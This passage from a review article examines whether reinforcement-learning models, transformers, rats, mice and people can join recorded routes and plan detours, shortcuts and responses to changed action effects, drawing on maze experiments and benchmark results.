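- In world B, going left pays 1 on both moves and going right pays 0. The recordings are left-right and right-left.

Each recording earns a return of 1, and the best possible return is 2 in both worlds. Cutting the recordings into training examples gives this list:

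| Move | Return-to-go | Action | Source in world A | Source in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Left | Left-left | Left-right |
| 1 | 1 | Right | Right-right | Right-left |
| 2 | 1 | Left | Left-left | Right-left |
| 2 | 0 | Right | Right-right | Left-right |

A model that learns from states, returns-to-go and actions receives the same four examples in either world, so it can't learn which world it is in. When asked for a return of 2, it should start by going right in world A and left in world B. If it goes left with probability p, it loses p on average in world A and 1 − p in world B, so its average loss is at least ½ in one of the two worlds.

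Whole trajectories do show which actions earn reward, because the drop in return-to-go from one move to the next is the reward for that move. The proof therefore applies only to models without a history. The Decision Transformer takes several past steps as input, and Zhou and colleagues give a separate argument for it.

That argument uses three states in a row. Actions A and B both move the agent to the next state, but A gives a reward of 1 and B gives none. One recording takes A then B, and the other takes B then A, so both have a return of 1. Taking A twice would give a return of 2. At the first state, the recordings have the same return-to-go but different actions. The proof assumes that a model given an unfamiliar request behaves like a mixture of the recorded cases that end in the same state. If asked for a return of 2 at the first state, the model would then choose each action half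 the time, so it could not reliably achieve that return.

This result depends on the theorem's assumption about how the network generalizes. At the second state, the recordings pair the higher return-to-go with the rewarded action. A network that extended this pattern to the first state would choose correctly, and real networks do extrapolate this way, though not reliably. The theorem therefore shows that a Decision Transformer can fail under that assumption, not that every Decision Transformer fails on every task of this sort.

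Zhou and colleagues built a maze in which half the recordings reached the goal by a roundabout route and the other half set off along the best route but stopped partway. The Decision Transformer averaged a return of 57.2, below the best recorded return of 71.8. CQL, a method that uses bootstrapping, also fell short, averaging 34.8 with large differences between runs.

The method that worked learned the dynamics from the recordings, generated imaginary trajectories by imitating the recorded behavior inside the learned model, and kept those with a higher predicted return than any recording. A return-conditioned network trained on these trajectories scored 91.5 on average. As with goal swapping, the network succeeded once another program had added the stitched routes to its training data.

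D4RL's ant mazes show an even wider gap between methods. In the results Lei and colleagues collected, the return-conditioned Decision Transformer scored below 1 out of 100 on all four medium and large tasks, while IQL, which learns values by bootstrapping, scored between 53 and 84. A low score alone can't show which ability a method lacks, and if the audit of D4RL is right, some of these tasks did not even require stitching.

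### Agents that learn values

These results suggest a simple rule: imitators don't stitch, and methods that bootstrap can. Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested the part of this rule that concerns bootstrapping. They distinguish two kinds of stitching according to whether the recorded trajectories meet:

- In *exact stitching*, one trajectory leads from s to some waypoint w and another leads from the same w to g.
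- In *generalized stitching*, trajectories lead away from s and others lead to g, but no waypoint connects them. The learner has to treat different states as similar enough to bridge the gap.

Paths rarely meet exactly outside small or simple worlds. The researchers compare an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, which will often cross its own path, with a fly in an empty room, which hardly ever will.

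They also separate closed tests from open ones. In a closed test, every solution can stay within the states visited in training. In an open test, a sensible solution is likely to pass through states not visited in training, so a failure may come from the unfamiliar states rather than an inability to join routes.

Their two box-moving tasks differ on both counts. The Quarters task, which tests a diagonal move, requires exact stitching. It becomes open with several boxes, because some can get ahead of the others, so the bootstrapping agent's collapse with four boxes is hard to interpret. With a single box this can't happen, and the result is easier to interpret. As the traditional view predicts, the bootstrapping agent was almost perfect with one box, while the two Monte Carlo learners did far worse than on their training task.

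In the Few-to-Many task, which is closed and requires generalized stitching, the agent must move more boxes in testing than in training. Most of the Monte Carlo learners succeeded, and one of them, contrastive RL, kept much of its performance even when it had trained on moving three boxes and had to move four. The one clear exception was a Monte Carlo version of DQN, a standard value-learning method. The researchers attributed its low score to poor exploration.

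Network size mattered more than the choice between Monte Carlo and bootstrapping. Both kinds of learner did better with a larger network (two blocks of four layers, with 1,024 units per layer) than with the standard one (two layers of 256 units). The researchers ran this comparison only on Few-to-Many, so it does not show that a larger network would be enough for the Monte Carlo learners to succeed on the Quarters task.

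The finding refutes the claim that stitching requires bootstrapping, but not the conclusion about imitators, because the Monte Carlo agents were not imitators. They estimated how valuable each action was for the requested goal and favored actions with higher estimates. They also collected 500 million steps of their own experience, with behavior that changed as they learned. An imitator trained on fixed recordings has no such estimates and cannot try actions for itself. Ghugare and colleagues had found that extra layers did not help the Decision Transformer, but their experiment used a different kind of network, training objective, and task. No experiment here varies these factors one at a time, so it remains unclear which of them made a larger network useful.

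Learning values without bootstrapping does not guarantee success either. When Lawson and colleagues compared methods on their fixed recordings, contrastive RL averaged only 4% in the point mazes but reached 82% in the medium ant maze with images as input. Whether the method can stitch evidently depends on the data and on how the network represents the states.

The evidence from Few-to-Many also has a gap, because agents could have moved all the boxes during training even though no training task required it. An exploring agent could pick up a box that was already in place, and these methods learn about goals from whatever states came later in the agent's own experience. An agent that happened to move all three boxes in one episode would have recorded the kind of pair that was supposed to be missing. To rule this out, experimenters would have to check what the agents did as well as the tasks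 they received.

### Flexible, or a fuller lookup table?

A model that passes only after goal swapping has not, strictly speaking, passed a test on unseen pairs, because the swapping program had already added many of the test pairs to the training examples. By this reasoning, swapping adds entries to the network's lookup table without making the network more flexible.

The mistakes these models make support this reading. Lei and colleagues found that a Decision Transformer trained with goal swapping could reach goals in the medium maze but often produced paths that crossed walls. They attribute this to swapped goals that were unreachable. Swapping by straight-line distance can easily create such goals, since two points on either side of a thin wall are close together. An agent that copies the swapped examples would also copy these errors, whereas one that had learned how the places connect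 would have a reason to avoid paths through walls.

The extra entries need not be arbitrary, though. Lawson and colleagues replaced the swapping program with a network that learns, by bootstrapping, which states tend to follow each action if the agent then follows the average policy β. Reaching a goal drawn from this network can require joining several recordings. When the network supplied half of the training goals, the imitator's average success in the four point mazes rose from 31% to 79%, compared with 50% for Ghugare and colleagues' method of swapping by clusters of nearby states. Its success in the largest maze rose from zero to 54%.

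They also proved what the imitator would learn if these goals were exact and replaced the recorded ones entirely. Its probability for each action would follow

π(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s) Q^β(s, a, g)

where Q^β is the value, for goal g, of taking action a and then going back to average past behavior. The policy therefore favors actions according to where they lead, which is more than can be said of plain trajectory reuse. But Q^β contains the same information as a successor representation of past behavior. The training process computes it in advance and the imitator stores the result. A policy like this can respond sensibly to a great many goals and still have no means of recomputing anything when the maze changes.

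Whether the model has become flexible depends on the kind of change being tested. The augmented model does change its choices appropriately for new combinations of familiar starts and goals, and a user who only wants it to arrive may not care how. To test whether the network itself can join routes, the experimenter needs pairs that the augmentation did not supply. Ghugare and colleagues proved that one round of swapping approximates a single join between recordings, provided that neighboring states lead to similar futures. A suitable test would therefore use goals that require two joins, after an audit of the examples exactly as the network received them. The result would depend on the agent's first choice, because once the agent has crossed into the next region, the rest of the route needs only one join, which the table covers.

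Other systems join pieces of trajectories only when given a start and a goal. Luo and colleagues trained a network on short pieces of trajectory. Given a start and a distant goal, it generates several overlapping pieces at once and adjusts each one to fit its neighbors until they form a continuous plan. It succeeded in every trial in all three of Ghugare and colleagues' point mazes. No training example had paired those starts with those goals, so a fuller table of start-goal pairs can't explain the result. However, the best number of pieces depends on the task, and someone has to choose it.

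*Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further in separating the two jobs. Its method takes a trained agent, searches a graph of recorded states for a chain of intermediate goals, and gives the agent these goals one by one. In a giant point maze with short training trips, two value-learning agents, HIQL and GCIQL, never succeeded alone, but with the search they succeeded in 81% and 98% of trials. In the next smaller maze, GCIQL succeeded in 29% of trials with or without the search. Where the search helped, the combined system could pursue goals that the agent alone could not, so crediting the agent with that ability requires testing it without the search.

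## Blocking the usual route

An imitator trained with goal swapping still relies on stored answers, which depend on the maze staying the same. Closing a passage tests how the imitator behaves when the maze changes.

Researchers use the word "detour" for three designs that demand different things of the subject:

- In a *closed-route test*, the experimenter shuts the usual route and leaves open another whose parts the subject already knows. The subject has to work out which of its known routes the closure affects.
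- In a *shortcut test*, the experimenter shuts the usual route and offers paths that the subject has never traveled, one of which leads straight to the goal. A list of known connections is no help here, because it doesn't include the new paths. The subject needs some estimate of the direction to the goal, and it can fail although it plans well over the connections it knows.
- In a *forced-deviation test*, the experimenter pushes the subject off its route and watches whether it recovers. Every passage stays open, so the subject only has to know how to reach the goal from where it lands, which lookup could do in the example maze.

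### Perceiving the block

A subject has no reason to choose another passage unless it detects that one is closed. A rat detects the closure when it reaches the barrier, but a model can detect it only if the closure changes its input.

Suppose a policy receives only its current position and its goal. At a closed door its action fails, so its next input is identical to the last one, and it assigns the same probabilities to its actions. If it always takes the most probable action, it will try the door forever. Any policy with these inputs would have the same trouble, however well it represented the maze, so the failure is not evidence for or against planning.

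The experimenter can supply the missing information in an image that shows the barrier, a record of recent moves that includes the failed one, or a sentence. A record of recent moves may not be enough if no action ever failed in training, because the model has had no chance to learn what a failed move means. The experimenter can address this by closing doors at random during training in parts of the maze that the test will not use. A model that learns to walk around those doors can perceive a closure but still hasn't practiced the detour in the test.

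Where the subject discovers the block also matters. If the barrier is visible from the junction, the subject can choose another route at once. If it is around a corner, the subject has to turn back first, and a model trained only on efficient routes may never have seen an agent turn back.

### Tolman and Honzik's three paths

In 1930, Tolman and C. H. Honzik published a closed-route test that is still a good model for the design. Three paths led from one junction to the same food, with path 1 the shortest and path 3 the longest. Paths 1 and 2 shared the last stretch before the food, while path 3 bypassed that stretch.

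The rats came to prefer the shorter paths. When a block stood on path 1 before it merged with path 2, they learned to go back and take path 2. In the critical trial, the block stood on the shared stretch for the first time, so it closed both paths. The rats ran down path 1, met the block and returned to the junction. Most of them then skipped path 2, their usual second choice, and took path 3.

The two positions of the block separate a simple rule from a search through the connections:

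| Position of the block | "Try the next favorite" | Search through known connections |
|---|---|---|
| On path 1, before the merge | Path 2 | Path 2 |
| On the shared stretch | Path 2 | Path 3 |

In both cases the rat runs down path 1, finds it closed and comes back. A rat that looked up memorized routes and tried something else after a failure would therefore make the same second choice both times. Only the first critical trial is informative, because after that a rat could learn to take path 3 whenever it meets the farther block.

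Tolman and Honzik described the choice of path 3 as insight, but others soon disputed this. One suggestion was that the choice was a forced movement, a turn caused by how the rat's body moves rather than by any knowledge of the maze. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reports that a later critic, Ciancia, also raised concerns about the method.

Another weakness of the design is that the farther block was new to the rats. A rat that responded to the novelty by avoiding its usual choices would also end up on path 3, because there were only three paths. A test for models can deal with both problems by using many mazes, varying which side the open path is on, and adding a rarely used path that also runs into the block.

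### The sunburst maze

In 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish used a sunburst maze to test whether rats would take a shortcut. First, 56 female rats learned to cross a table, enter a runway on the far side and follow it through one left turn and two right turns to food. Each rat had made the full journey five times by the test day. The experimenters then removed the food box, blocked the runway just beyond the table and attached 18 straight paths that fanned out from the table's edge. Path 6 led very close to where the food had been.

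Three rats never settled on a path. Nineteen of the 53 rats that the experimenters scored (36%) ran to the end of path 6. Nine chose path 1, the outermost path on the food's side, and the rats chose no other path much more often than chance would predict.

The experimenters counted a choice only when a rat reached the end of a path, 1.83 meters from the table, so the rats had plenty of time to explore. Every rat tried the blocked runway first, then looked into more than one other path before choosing. The average choice took about three and a half minutes, and the fastest took 85 seconds. The rats' final choices were therefore not immediate responses to finding the block.

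The experimenters also excluded the six leftmost paths from the results. These were shorter than the rest because the room was too small. If a rat ran to the end of one, they recorded its next choice instead. With 12 paths left, random choice would send about four of the 53 rats down each, so 19 is still far above chance. Because of this rule, though, the 36% may include rats whose first choice led away from the food.

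The most common objection is that the rats could have been approaching a desk lamp as a beacon, a cue near the goal that an animal can head for without knowing any route. The lamp stood behind the food box, pointed down the last stretch of the runway, and was the only light in the room, and it stayed on during the test. Tolman and his colleagues replied that the lamp's reflector hid the direct light from the test paths, and that rats heading for the light would have chosen paths 5 and 7 about as often as path 6. Duvelle and Grieves point out that the rats had time to compare the view from several paths, and that nobody knows how bright the lamp looked from each.

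Later experimenters moved the lamp, and their rats did not follow it. In a circular version of the maze, the food and the lamp were on one side of the table and the trained runway started on the other. Most rats chose paths next to the runway, and these paths led directly away from the food and the lamp. These results count against the beacon explanation for rats. But these rats didn't take the shortcut either, so we can't tell from them what guided the original 19 rats.

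The rats in the sunburst experiment may also have been steering by their home cages. A year later, Ritchie, working in the same laboratory, found that rats in a plus maze were steering by the position of their home cages in the room. Their performance changed dramatically when he removed the cages. The 1946 sunburst paper does not report where the rats' cages were.

### Eighty years of replications

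Including the original, Duvelle and Grieves found 13 published studies that used the sunburst maze or a close variant, with 47 separate experiments. They classified each experiment by the kind of path that subjects chose most often, provided that they chose it more often than chance:

| Most frequent choice | Share of experiments | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A path next to the trained one | 32% | 15 |
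| No clear preference | 26% | 12 |
| The shortcut | 17% | 8 |
| A path with no special feature | 13% | 6 |
| A path picked out by a light or other cue | 6% | 3 |
| An outermost path | 6% | 3 |

The classification favored the shortcut, because ties between the shortcut and another kind of path counted as shortcutting. The eight successes include the original experiment and a group of only four blind rats. In another success, by Harley, the shortcut was also one of the two paths next to the trained path. When she repeated the experiment, most of the rats took the other adjacent path.

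The 17% gives every group equal weight, whether it had four rats or 53, so it is not the share of animals that took the shortcut. It is also not strictly a replication rate, because many of the experiments deliberately changed the maze or the lighting. The closest replications, by Gentry and colleagues in 1947 and Birch and Korn in 1958, are more informative. Both groups of researchers reproduced the apparatus and the training schedule, and neither found a preference for the shortcut. In one of Birch and Korn's experiments, 53% of the rats made no final choice at all.

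Duvelle and Grieves looked for a difference that could explain the original result but did not find one. Tolman's rats came from lines bred for good or poor maze performance, but both lines chose the shortcut about equally often. Tolman's rats had also spent 18 days in another maze beforehand, which may have made them calmer explorers. Some of the later rats had more training than Tolman's, which tends to strengthen habits, but others had the same amount and still did not take the shortcut.

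The preference for adjacent paths is much easier to reproduce. Harley reported that more than 90% of 126 rats chose one of the two paths beside the trained one. When experimenters in another study removed those two paths, the rats chose the next nearest. The rats seem to be reusing a trajectory, choosing whichever available path most resembles the movement that used to work.

The psychologist David Olton proposed a more charitable reading. The trained route was roundabout, so a sensible animal might try to rejoin it beyond the block rather than risk an unknown path. If rats did this, they should prefer the adjacent path that is more likely to cross the old route. Duvelle and Grieves checked this across the experiments and found no such preference. Part of the tendency to choose adjacent paths may not come from learning, because rats that had never run the route also favored the paths beside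 it until the experimenters removed the route.

A rat can fail to take the shortcut even when its sense of direction is intact. Muir and Taube recorded from neurons that fire when a rat faces a particular direction. In 16 tests with four rats, the animals chose the shortcut first only once, although the directions to which these neurons responded had shifted by less than one degree on average since training.

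The design may also disturb the behavior it is meant to measure. A shortcut tests flexible goal pursuit only if it is new, but adding a fan of new paths makes a familiar place strange, and rats in strange places tend to explore or become anxious. Harley partly avoided this problem by keeping her paths visible but closed throughout training.

### People in virtual sunburst mazes

People can report what they know about a maze, which makes it possible to compare their knowledge with their choices. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, had 60 people walk a virtual copy of the sunburst maze through a headset. After seven training trips, each person faced the 18 new corridors once. There were three groups of 20:

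- With a light above the goal in training and in the test, the median choice fell between paths 6 and 7, close to the shortcut. Only 20% chose path 6 itself.
- With even lighting and no lamp, the median choice was path 9, directly beside the blocked route.
- With a light that moved to the opposite side before the test, the median was again path 9.

The light clearly helped the first group, but the third group did not follow it to its new position, which would have meant choosing around path 14. Moving the light seems to have made it useless to them. In another virtual sunburst maze, by Doner and colleagues, many people did follow the light when it moved. Adding more landmarks to that maze barely changed the proportion taking the shortcut, from 13.2% to 13.6%.

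Wilson and Wilson then returned everyone to the training maze and asked them to point at the goal. The three groups were off by an average of 32, 33 and 26 degrees, which did not differ significantly, while random pointing would be off by an average of 90 degrees. Most people also drew a fairly accurate plan of the maze. The group without a lamp had mostly avoided the shortcut, but they pointed to the goal about as well as the group that had taken paths near the shortcut.

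So people had usable knowledge of the goal's location but didn't necessarily act on it. Wilson and Wilson doubt that a mental map guided the choices, because how well a person drew the plan did not predict their path or their pointing. They suggest that people worked out the plan only when asked to draw it.

### Mice that went from one food site to another

In *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues recently tested mice for shortcuts in an open round arena instead of a fan of unfamiliar paths. The arena was 120 centimeters across and had 100 holes in the floor. Each mouse always entered from the same place. It first learned to find food in a hole at site A over 18 trials, and then learned that the food had moved to site B. In the probe trial, both holes were empty.

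Five of the eight mice went to B, found nothing and continued to A. Their paths between the two sites were about as direct as well-practiced trips from the entrance. Two visited A and then B, and the last went from B back to the entrance and then to A.

The mice could have calculated the new direction from two they already knew. If A is 70 centimeters ahead of the entrance and 30 to the left, and B is 40 ahead and 40 to the right, subtracting B's position from A's puts A 30 centimeters ahead of B and 70 to its left. Xu and colleagues propose a calculation of this kind, based on the animal's sense of its own movement. It requires knowing distances and directions, but not how passages connect, because an open arena has no passages.

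The controls against beacons are much stronger than in 1946. The experimenters washed and rotated the floor between trials and used no landmarks in this part of the study. For another eight mice, they moved the entrance to the opposite side before the probe. These mice went to where B and then A would have been if the whole arena had rotated with the entrance, so a smell or sight at the real A could not have drawn them there.

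The evidence that the route was new is weaker. During training on B, three of the five mice had sometimes checked the old site A first and then run straight to B, so they had practiced the same line in the opposite direction. Reversing a known path is still more than repeating it, but only two of the eight mice took the direct route from B to A without such practice.

The mouse result is compatible with the sunburst replications. The mouse arena looked the same in the probe as in training, and the mice could walk in any direction from any point. In the sunburst maze, an animal had to commit to one of many unfamiliar corridors in an apparatus that had changed since training. An experimenter testing whether a model can find a shortcut should follow the mouse design and keep the surroundings the same as in training.

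### Taxi routes with forced turns

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether models that give driving directions can recover from a wrong turn. They represented Manhattan as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections. Each training sequence contained a starting intersection, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "north" or "east". They trained transformers on three kinds of route:

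- *Shortest paths*: 2.9 million sequences, each following the shortest route.
- *Noisy shortest paths*: 31 million sequences, each following the shortest route after random changes to the street lengths, which stand in for traffic.
- *Random walks*: 91 million sequences of arbitrary turns, each with its end point as the destination.

The conditioned models were tested on pairs of starts and destinations they had not seen in training. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-paths model were the shortest possible. By the standard of the previous section, the models did very well.

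The researchers then interfered with the driving. At every step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen direction with another legal one and let the model continue. They made sure that a route to the destination still existed. The table shows the percentage of valid routes when the replacement was random:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
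| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

In a harsher version, the researchers always substituted the legal direction that the model ranked lowest. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 93% of the time with detours at half the steps, and 51% with detours at three quarters.

A simple calculation suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the shortest-paths model fail. Its training sequences contain about 38 directions on average. On a trip of that length, a 1% chance of a forced detour at each step gives a 32% chance of at least one, and the model failed on 31% of trips. The calculation is rough because the test trips varied in length.

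Vafa and colleagues call these interventions detours, but they are forced deviations in which no street closes. The model's input contains the turn the researchers substituted, with no sign that the model's own choice was unavailable, and the model could still take the street it originally chose if it returned there. A driver who knew the way from every intersection would pass this test without knowing that streets can close, so the random-walk model's success is not evidence that it could plan around a barrier.

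The other models may have failed because they tracked their position incorrectly, even if they could produce a route from where they landed. They never receive their current position, so they have to work it out from the starting point and the turns taken so far. The forced turn could disrupt this tracking because no efficient driver in the training data would have made it. To test this, the experimenter could begin a new sequence with the landing point as the start. If the model then reaches the destination, it can produce the route, and the forced turn had disrupted its tracking.

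A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the noisy-paths model's fall from 96% to 3%. Manhattan's intersections form about 21 million pairs of a current position and a destination, and that model's training data contained 1.7 billion tokens, or about 80 for each pair. The tokens are surely spread unevenly across the pairs, but that would not explain so large a fall. The random-walk data had nearly three times as many tokens. More importantly, it included every kind of wrong turn followed by a continuation to the destination, which gave a model trained on it examples of how to continue after a mistake.

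### The maps behind the routes

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by each model's directions. They generated 6,400 routes between randomly chosen intersections, and their program added a false street only when no real one could account for a direction. The random-walk model's map contained impossible streets, including one labeled northwest that ran east and others that would have had to pass over the streets in between.

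The researchers tested whether these were isolated, random errors by a model with a good map. They took correct routes and inserted random errors at the model's own error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan than the map drawn from the model's routes, so the model's errors were not random.

Another test compared two ways of arriving at the same intersection with the same destination. The same onward routes should be possible either way, but the models' next moves depended partly on how they had arrived. The random-walk model treated the two arrivals alike for only half of the positions tested, and the other two models did so for 10% or fewer.

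The random-walk model thus had an incoherent map, even though it recovered from nearly every forced turn. A model can evidently recover by drawing on many familiar situations that do not fit together into one consistent layout. The experiment included no closed streets, so it is still unknown whether such a model could reroute around one.

The same contrast appeared in the board game Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing transformers, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Both played legally when no moves were replaced. When the researchers replaced 1% of moves with other legal ones, the championship model completed a legal game 66% of the time. When they replaced 10%, it did so only 5% of the time. The synthetic-game model completed a legal game at least 96% of the time, even with half the moves replaced. As with the taxi routes, a model trained only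 on purposeful behavior had little experience of the positions that follow a strange move.

### Closed doors in text and images

Experimenters can tell a language model in a sentence that a route is closed, so they can run a closed-route test without retraining it. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) ran such a test on models of that year in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*. In one prompt, a lobby has two doors. The first leads through rooms 1 and 3 to ten dollars in room 5, and the second leads through rooms 2 and 4 to fifty dollars in room 6. In a later message, the experimenters add a new route through rooms 7 and 8 to room 6 and say that the regular door to the money is now blocked. The model has to answer which room to enter from the lobby.

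The correct answer is room 7. In the shortcut version, room 7 leads directly to room 6. Unlike a shortcut in the sunburst maze, the new door has a destination stated in the text. The model must combine connections but can ignore direction and distance.

The scores below are the proportion of correct answers, averaged over several layouts and settings. "Ordinary" means finding the most rewarding route before anything changed.

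| Model | Ordinary | Detour | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Claude 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models had no ready-made ability to plan. GPT-4 did almost as well after a closure as before one, so its main difficulty was with routes of any kind in these layouts, rather than with the closure. When the prompt also told it to reason step by step, its score on the basic shortcut task rose to 1.00.

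On more tangled layouts, the models could usually list which rooms connected to which, but when asked for a route, they invented connections, went around in circles or took needlessly long paths. In one layout made of tightly linked clusters, GPT-4 could state the individual moves, but at its least random setting it failed all 30 attempts to search through them for the shortest path into a neighboring cluster.

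Those scores are from 2023, and by January 2026 ChatGPT-5.2 could solve mazes presented as images almost without error. The test used 20 mazes, ten of which had a sealed exit, and each maze was presented five times. The model had to draw a route or report that none existed. It was right in 99 of 100 trials with English instructions and in all 100 with Croatian ones. Gemini 3 was right in 3% of the English trials, and GPT-4o and Grok in none. The unsuccessful models often drew lines through walls.

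Unlike an ordinary detour test, the sealed mazes require a system to establish that every way out is closed. It cannot answer every maze correctly by always producing a plausible-looking route, which would fail all the sealed mazes, or by always reporting a dead end, which would fail all the others.

ChatGPT-5.2's output described treating the corridors as a network and running breadth-first search, which explores all places one step away, then all places two steps away, and so on. If this description is accurate, the whole system was a planner in the sense used here, although a conventional algorithm did the search. The result shows less about resistance to habit, because the model received each maze complete and had no practiced route to give up. To test that resistance, an experimenter could have a model travel the same route successfully many times in one session, then close a door along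 the route and record the model's next move.

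## Changing what the actions do

Closing a passage cancels the effect of one action. An experimenter can also leave every passage open and change where the actions lead. This makes some of any goal-action pairings the subject stored in training wrong, and the subject has a reason to act differently only if it chooses actions for their effects. Moving only the goal does not test this, because every action still does what it did in training and a subject can succeed with stored pairings.

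Suppose two actions at J in the example maze swap effects, so that "go to A" leads to B and "go to B" leads to A. The agent starts at S with a request to reach H. With outcome-matched lookup, the agent retrieves the recorded path from J through B to H, chooses "go to B", and lands at A, where the only exit leads to G. A planner whose model of the maze includes the swap chooses "go to A", arrives at B and continues to H.

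A request for G would be a poor test of the same swap, because lookup would reach G within the four-move limit without accounting for the change. It would choose "go to A", land at B, and then follow the recording that went from B through C to G.

The experimenter must also decide where the subject learns about the swap. If the subject can try both actions at J, the successor representation may pass too. With a learning rate of ½, one try of each action makes its two entries for H equal at 0.225, and a second try makes the correct action's entry larger. In a maze with steering controls, the experimenter could instead teach the swap in a separate room. But a planner that stores each action's result separately for each place would learn nothing about J there, so this version also requires the subject to treat the swap as a general rule.

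For each main design, the table lists what the subject may experience before the probe trial and what would give away the answer or spoil the test.

| Design | What changes | What the subject may experience | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Two actions trade effects | Trying both actions away from the test route | Trips to the goal after the swap |
| Rewiring | A later state leads somewhere new | Visits that begin at the later state | Trips that begin at the first choice |
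| Contingency degradation | The outcome arrives with or without the action | Free deliveries of the outcome | Any new penalty for acting |
| Added chance | An action has several possible results | Many tries, lucky and unlucky | A selection of only the lucky tries |

As with a closed passage, a model with fixed weights can learn of the change only through its input, for example from a sentence or a few recorded moves that show what an action now does. If a model receives only its current state and a goal, the experimenter has to retrain it on moves from the changed part of the maze, and the test then evaluates the retraining as well as the model.

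### When the outcome comes anyway

In contingency degradation, an animal first learns to press a lever for food, and then the food also arrives when it does not press. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) reports that animals then press less. The paper concludes that the animal keeps updating an association between the action and its outcome and uses it to choose what to do.

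The relevant quantity is a difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose one press in ten produces a pellet and no pellets come without a press, so ΔP is 0.1. If the experimenter adds free pellets at the same rate during periods without a press, ΔP falls to 0. Food still follows a press as often as before, so if reward simply strengthens the preceding response, there is no direct reason for pressing to decline.

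Free food can also reduce an action indirectly, by making the animal less hungry or by rewarding whatever else it is doing, such as waiting at the food tray. Training two actions with different foods and then giving away only one of the foods helps rule out these explanations. Less hunger or more waiting should reduce both actions, while knowledge of what each action produces should mainly reduce the one whose food is now free.

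With a model, the experimenter also has to give the useless action a downside. Otherwise, an agent that pursues only the outcome has no reason to stop pressing. The experimenter can add a small penalty for each press, or limit the number of moves so that each press uses up one the agent could use elsewhere.

### Rewired sequences in people

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task that Momennejad and colleagues used in 2017 to compare how people adjust to changed rewards and to changed connections. People first saw two sequences of three pictures, and each sequence ended in a different reward. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with one change. In *reward revaluation*, the two rewards traded places. In *transition revaluation*, the two final pictures traded places and kept their rewards. Finally, people chose which first picture they would rather start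 from.

For example, let 1 → 3 → 5 pay 10 and 2 → 4 → 6 pay 1. The second phase starts at 3 and 4, so nobody sees what now follows from 1 or 2:

| | Second phase | Planner then prefers | Successor representation then prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward revaluation | 3 → 5 pays 1, 4 → 6 pays 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Transition revaluation | 3 → 6 pays 1, 4 → 5 pays 10 | 2 | 1 |

Picture 3 loses the same amount of value in both conditions, and picture 4 gains the same amount. A planner therefore changes its preference in both conditions. A model-free learner doesn't change its preference in either, because it has no new experience of pictures 1 and 2. The successor representation still predicts that picture 1 leads to picture 5. That prediction remains correct when picture 5 has lost its reward, but it is wrong when picture 3 no longer leads to picture 5. The learner can't use the new connection to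 correct its table of predictions because, as Carvalho and colleagues explain, the table keeps only the accumulated result of the individual transitions, not the transitions themselves.

People switched their preference after both kinds of change, but less reliably after the rewiring. A pure planner should have adapted equally well to both, and a pure successor representation should not have adapted to the rewiring at all. A mixture of the two fits the intermediate result.

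A planner that learns about connections more slowly than about rewards would also do worse when connections change than when rewards change. To rule out this explanation, Momennejad and colleagues added *policy revaluation*, in which a large reward appears in a place that people had learned to avoid because it held nothing. The slow planner should handle this well, because no connection changes. The successor representation should do poorly, because it predicts future visits from past behavior, and people had rarely gone to that place. People did worse here than in ordinary reward revaluation, which favored the successor representation.

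A larger study by Musial and colleagues did not replicate that last result: people did about as well in policy revaluation as in reward revaluation. In the study, 520 people chose paths through ten connected places. They had 24 trials to learn the best path, nine trials that started partway along and revealed the change, and five test trials from the original start that ended before any outcome appeared. There was again a clear gap between reward and transition revaluation. Among the 130 light drinkers who did the task in a virtual apartment, changing the connections between places affected choices no more than a control condition in which the best path stayed the same.

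The slow planner is therefore a possible explanation again. Musial and colleagues prefer a successor representation that treats all paths as equally likely. People could have formed it in the first four trials, when the experimenters made them take each path once. This model fitted the choices somewhat better. People also answered faster after the rewiring (552 milliseconds on average) than after a changed reward (599), although a planner would have to search in both cases. Since the researchers arrived at this model after seeing the data, it needs a new test. They suggest giving people more trials with the rewired part, where a planner would improve with practice but a successor representation would not.

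### A detour among uncertain losses

Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer (2017), in *The detour problem in a stochastic environment*, tested people with a blocked route when the shortest way was often a bad one. People moved a marker around a grid of four by seven cells with invisible obstacles. They earned 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for most moves, but they usually lost much more in some cells, up to 75 points four times out of five. People practiced for six rounds with changing starts and goals, and the experimenters then blocked the best route on a third of the test trials. The experimenters had told people that an accident might close a route, but people discovered a block only when they ran into it.

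In the first experiment, people who reached the block had to go back one cell and choose between two routes. One took five more moves and risked the 75-point loss. The other took nine moves and included a guaranteed 45-point loss, but was better by about ten points on average. Of 19 people, 17 took the longer route on at least 10 of the 13 blocked trials. In a second experiment with more routes and more uncertain losses, 27 of 36 people reliably found the best detour, seven settled on the next best, and two did not re-plan.

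A person could succeed by taking their next favorite route, as with the nearer block in Tolman and Honzik's maze. The start and goal also stayed the same throughout the test in these two experiments, so people could learn a fixed response to the accident. The third experiment is stronger because it varied the start and goal, and each start-goal pair appeared with a block only twice. Five of its 32 participants planned well when every route was open but failed to find the best detours.

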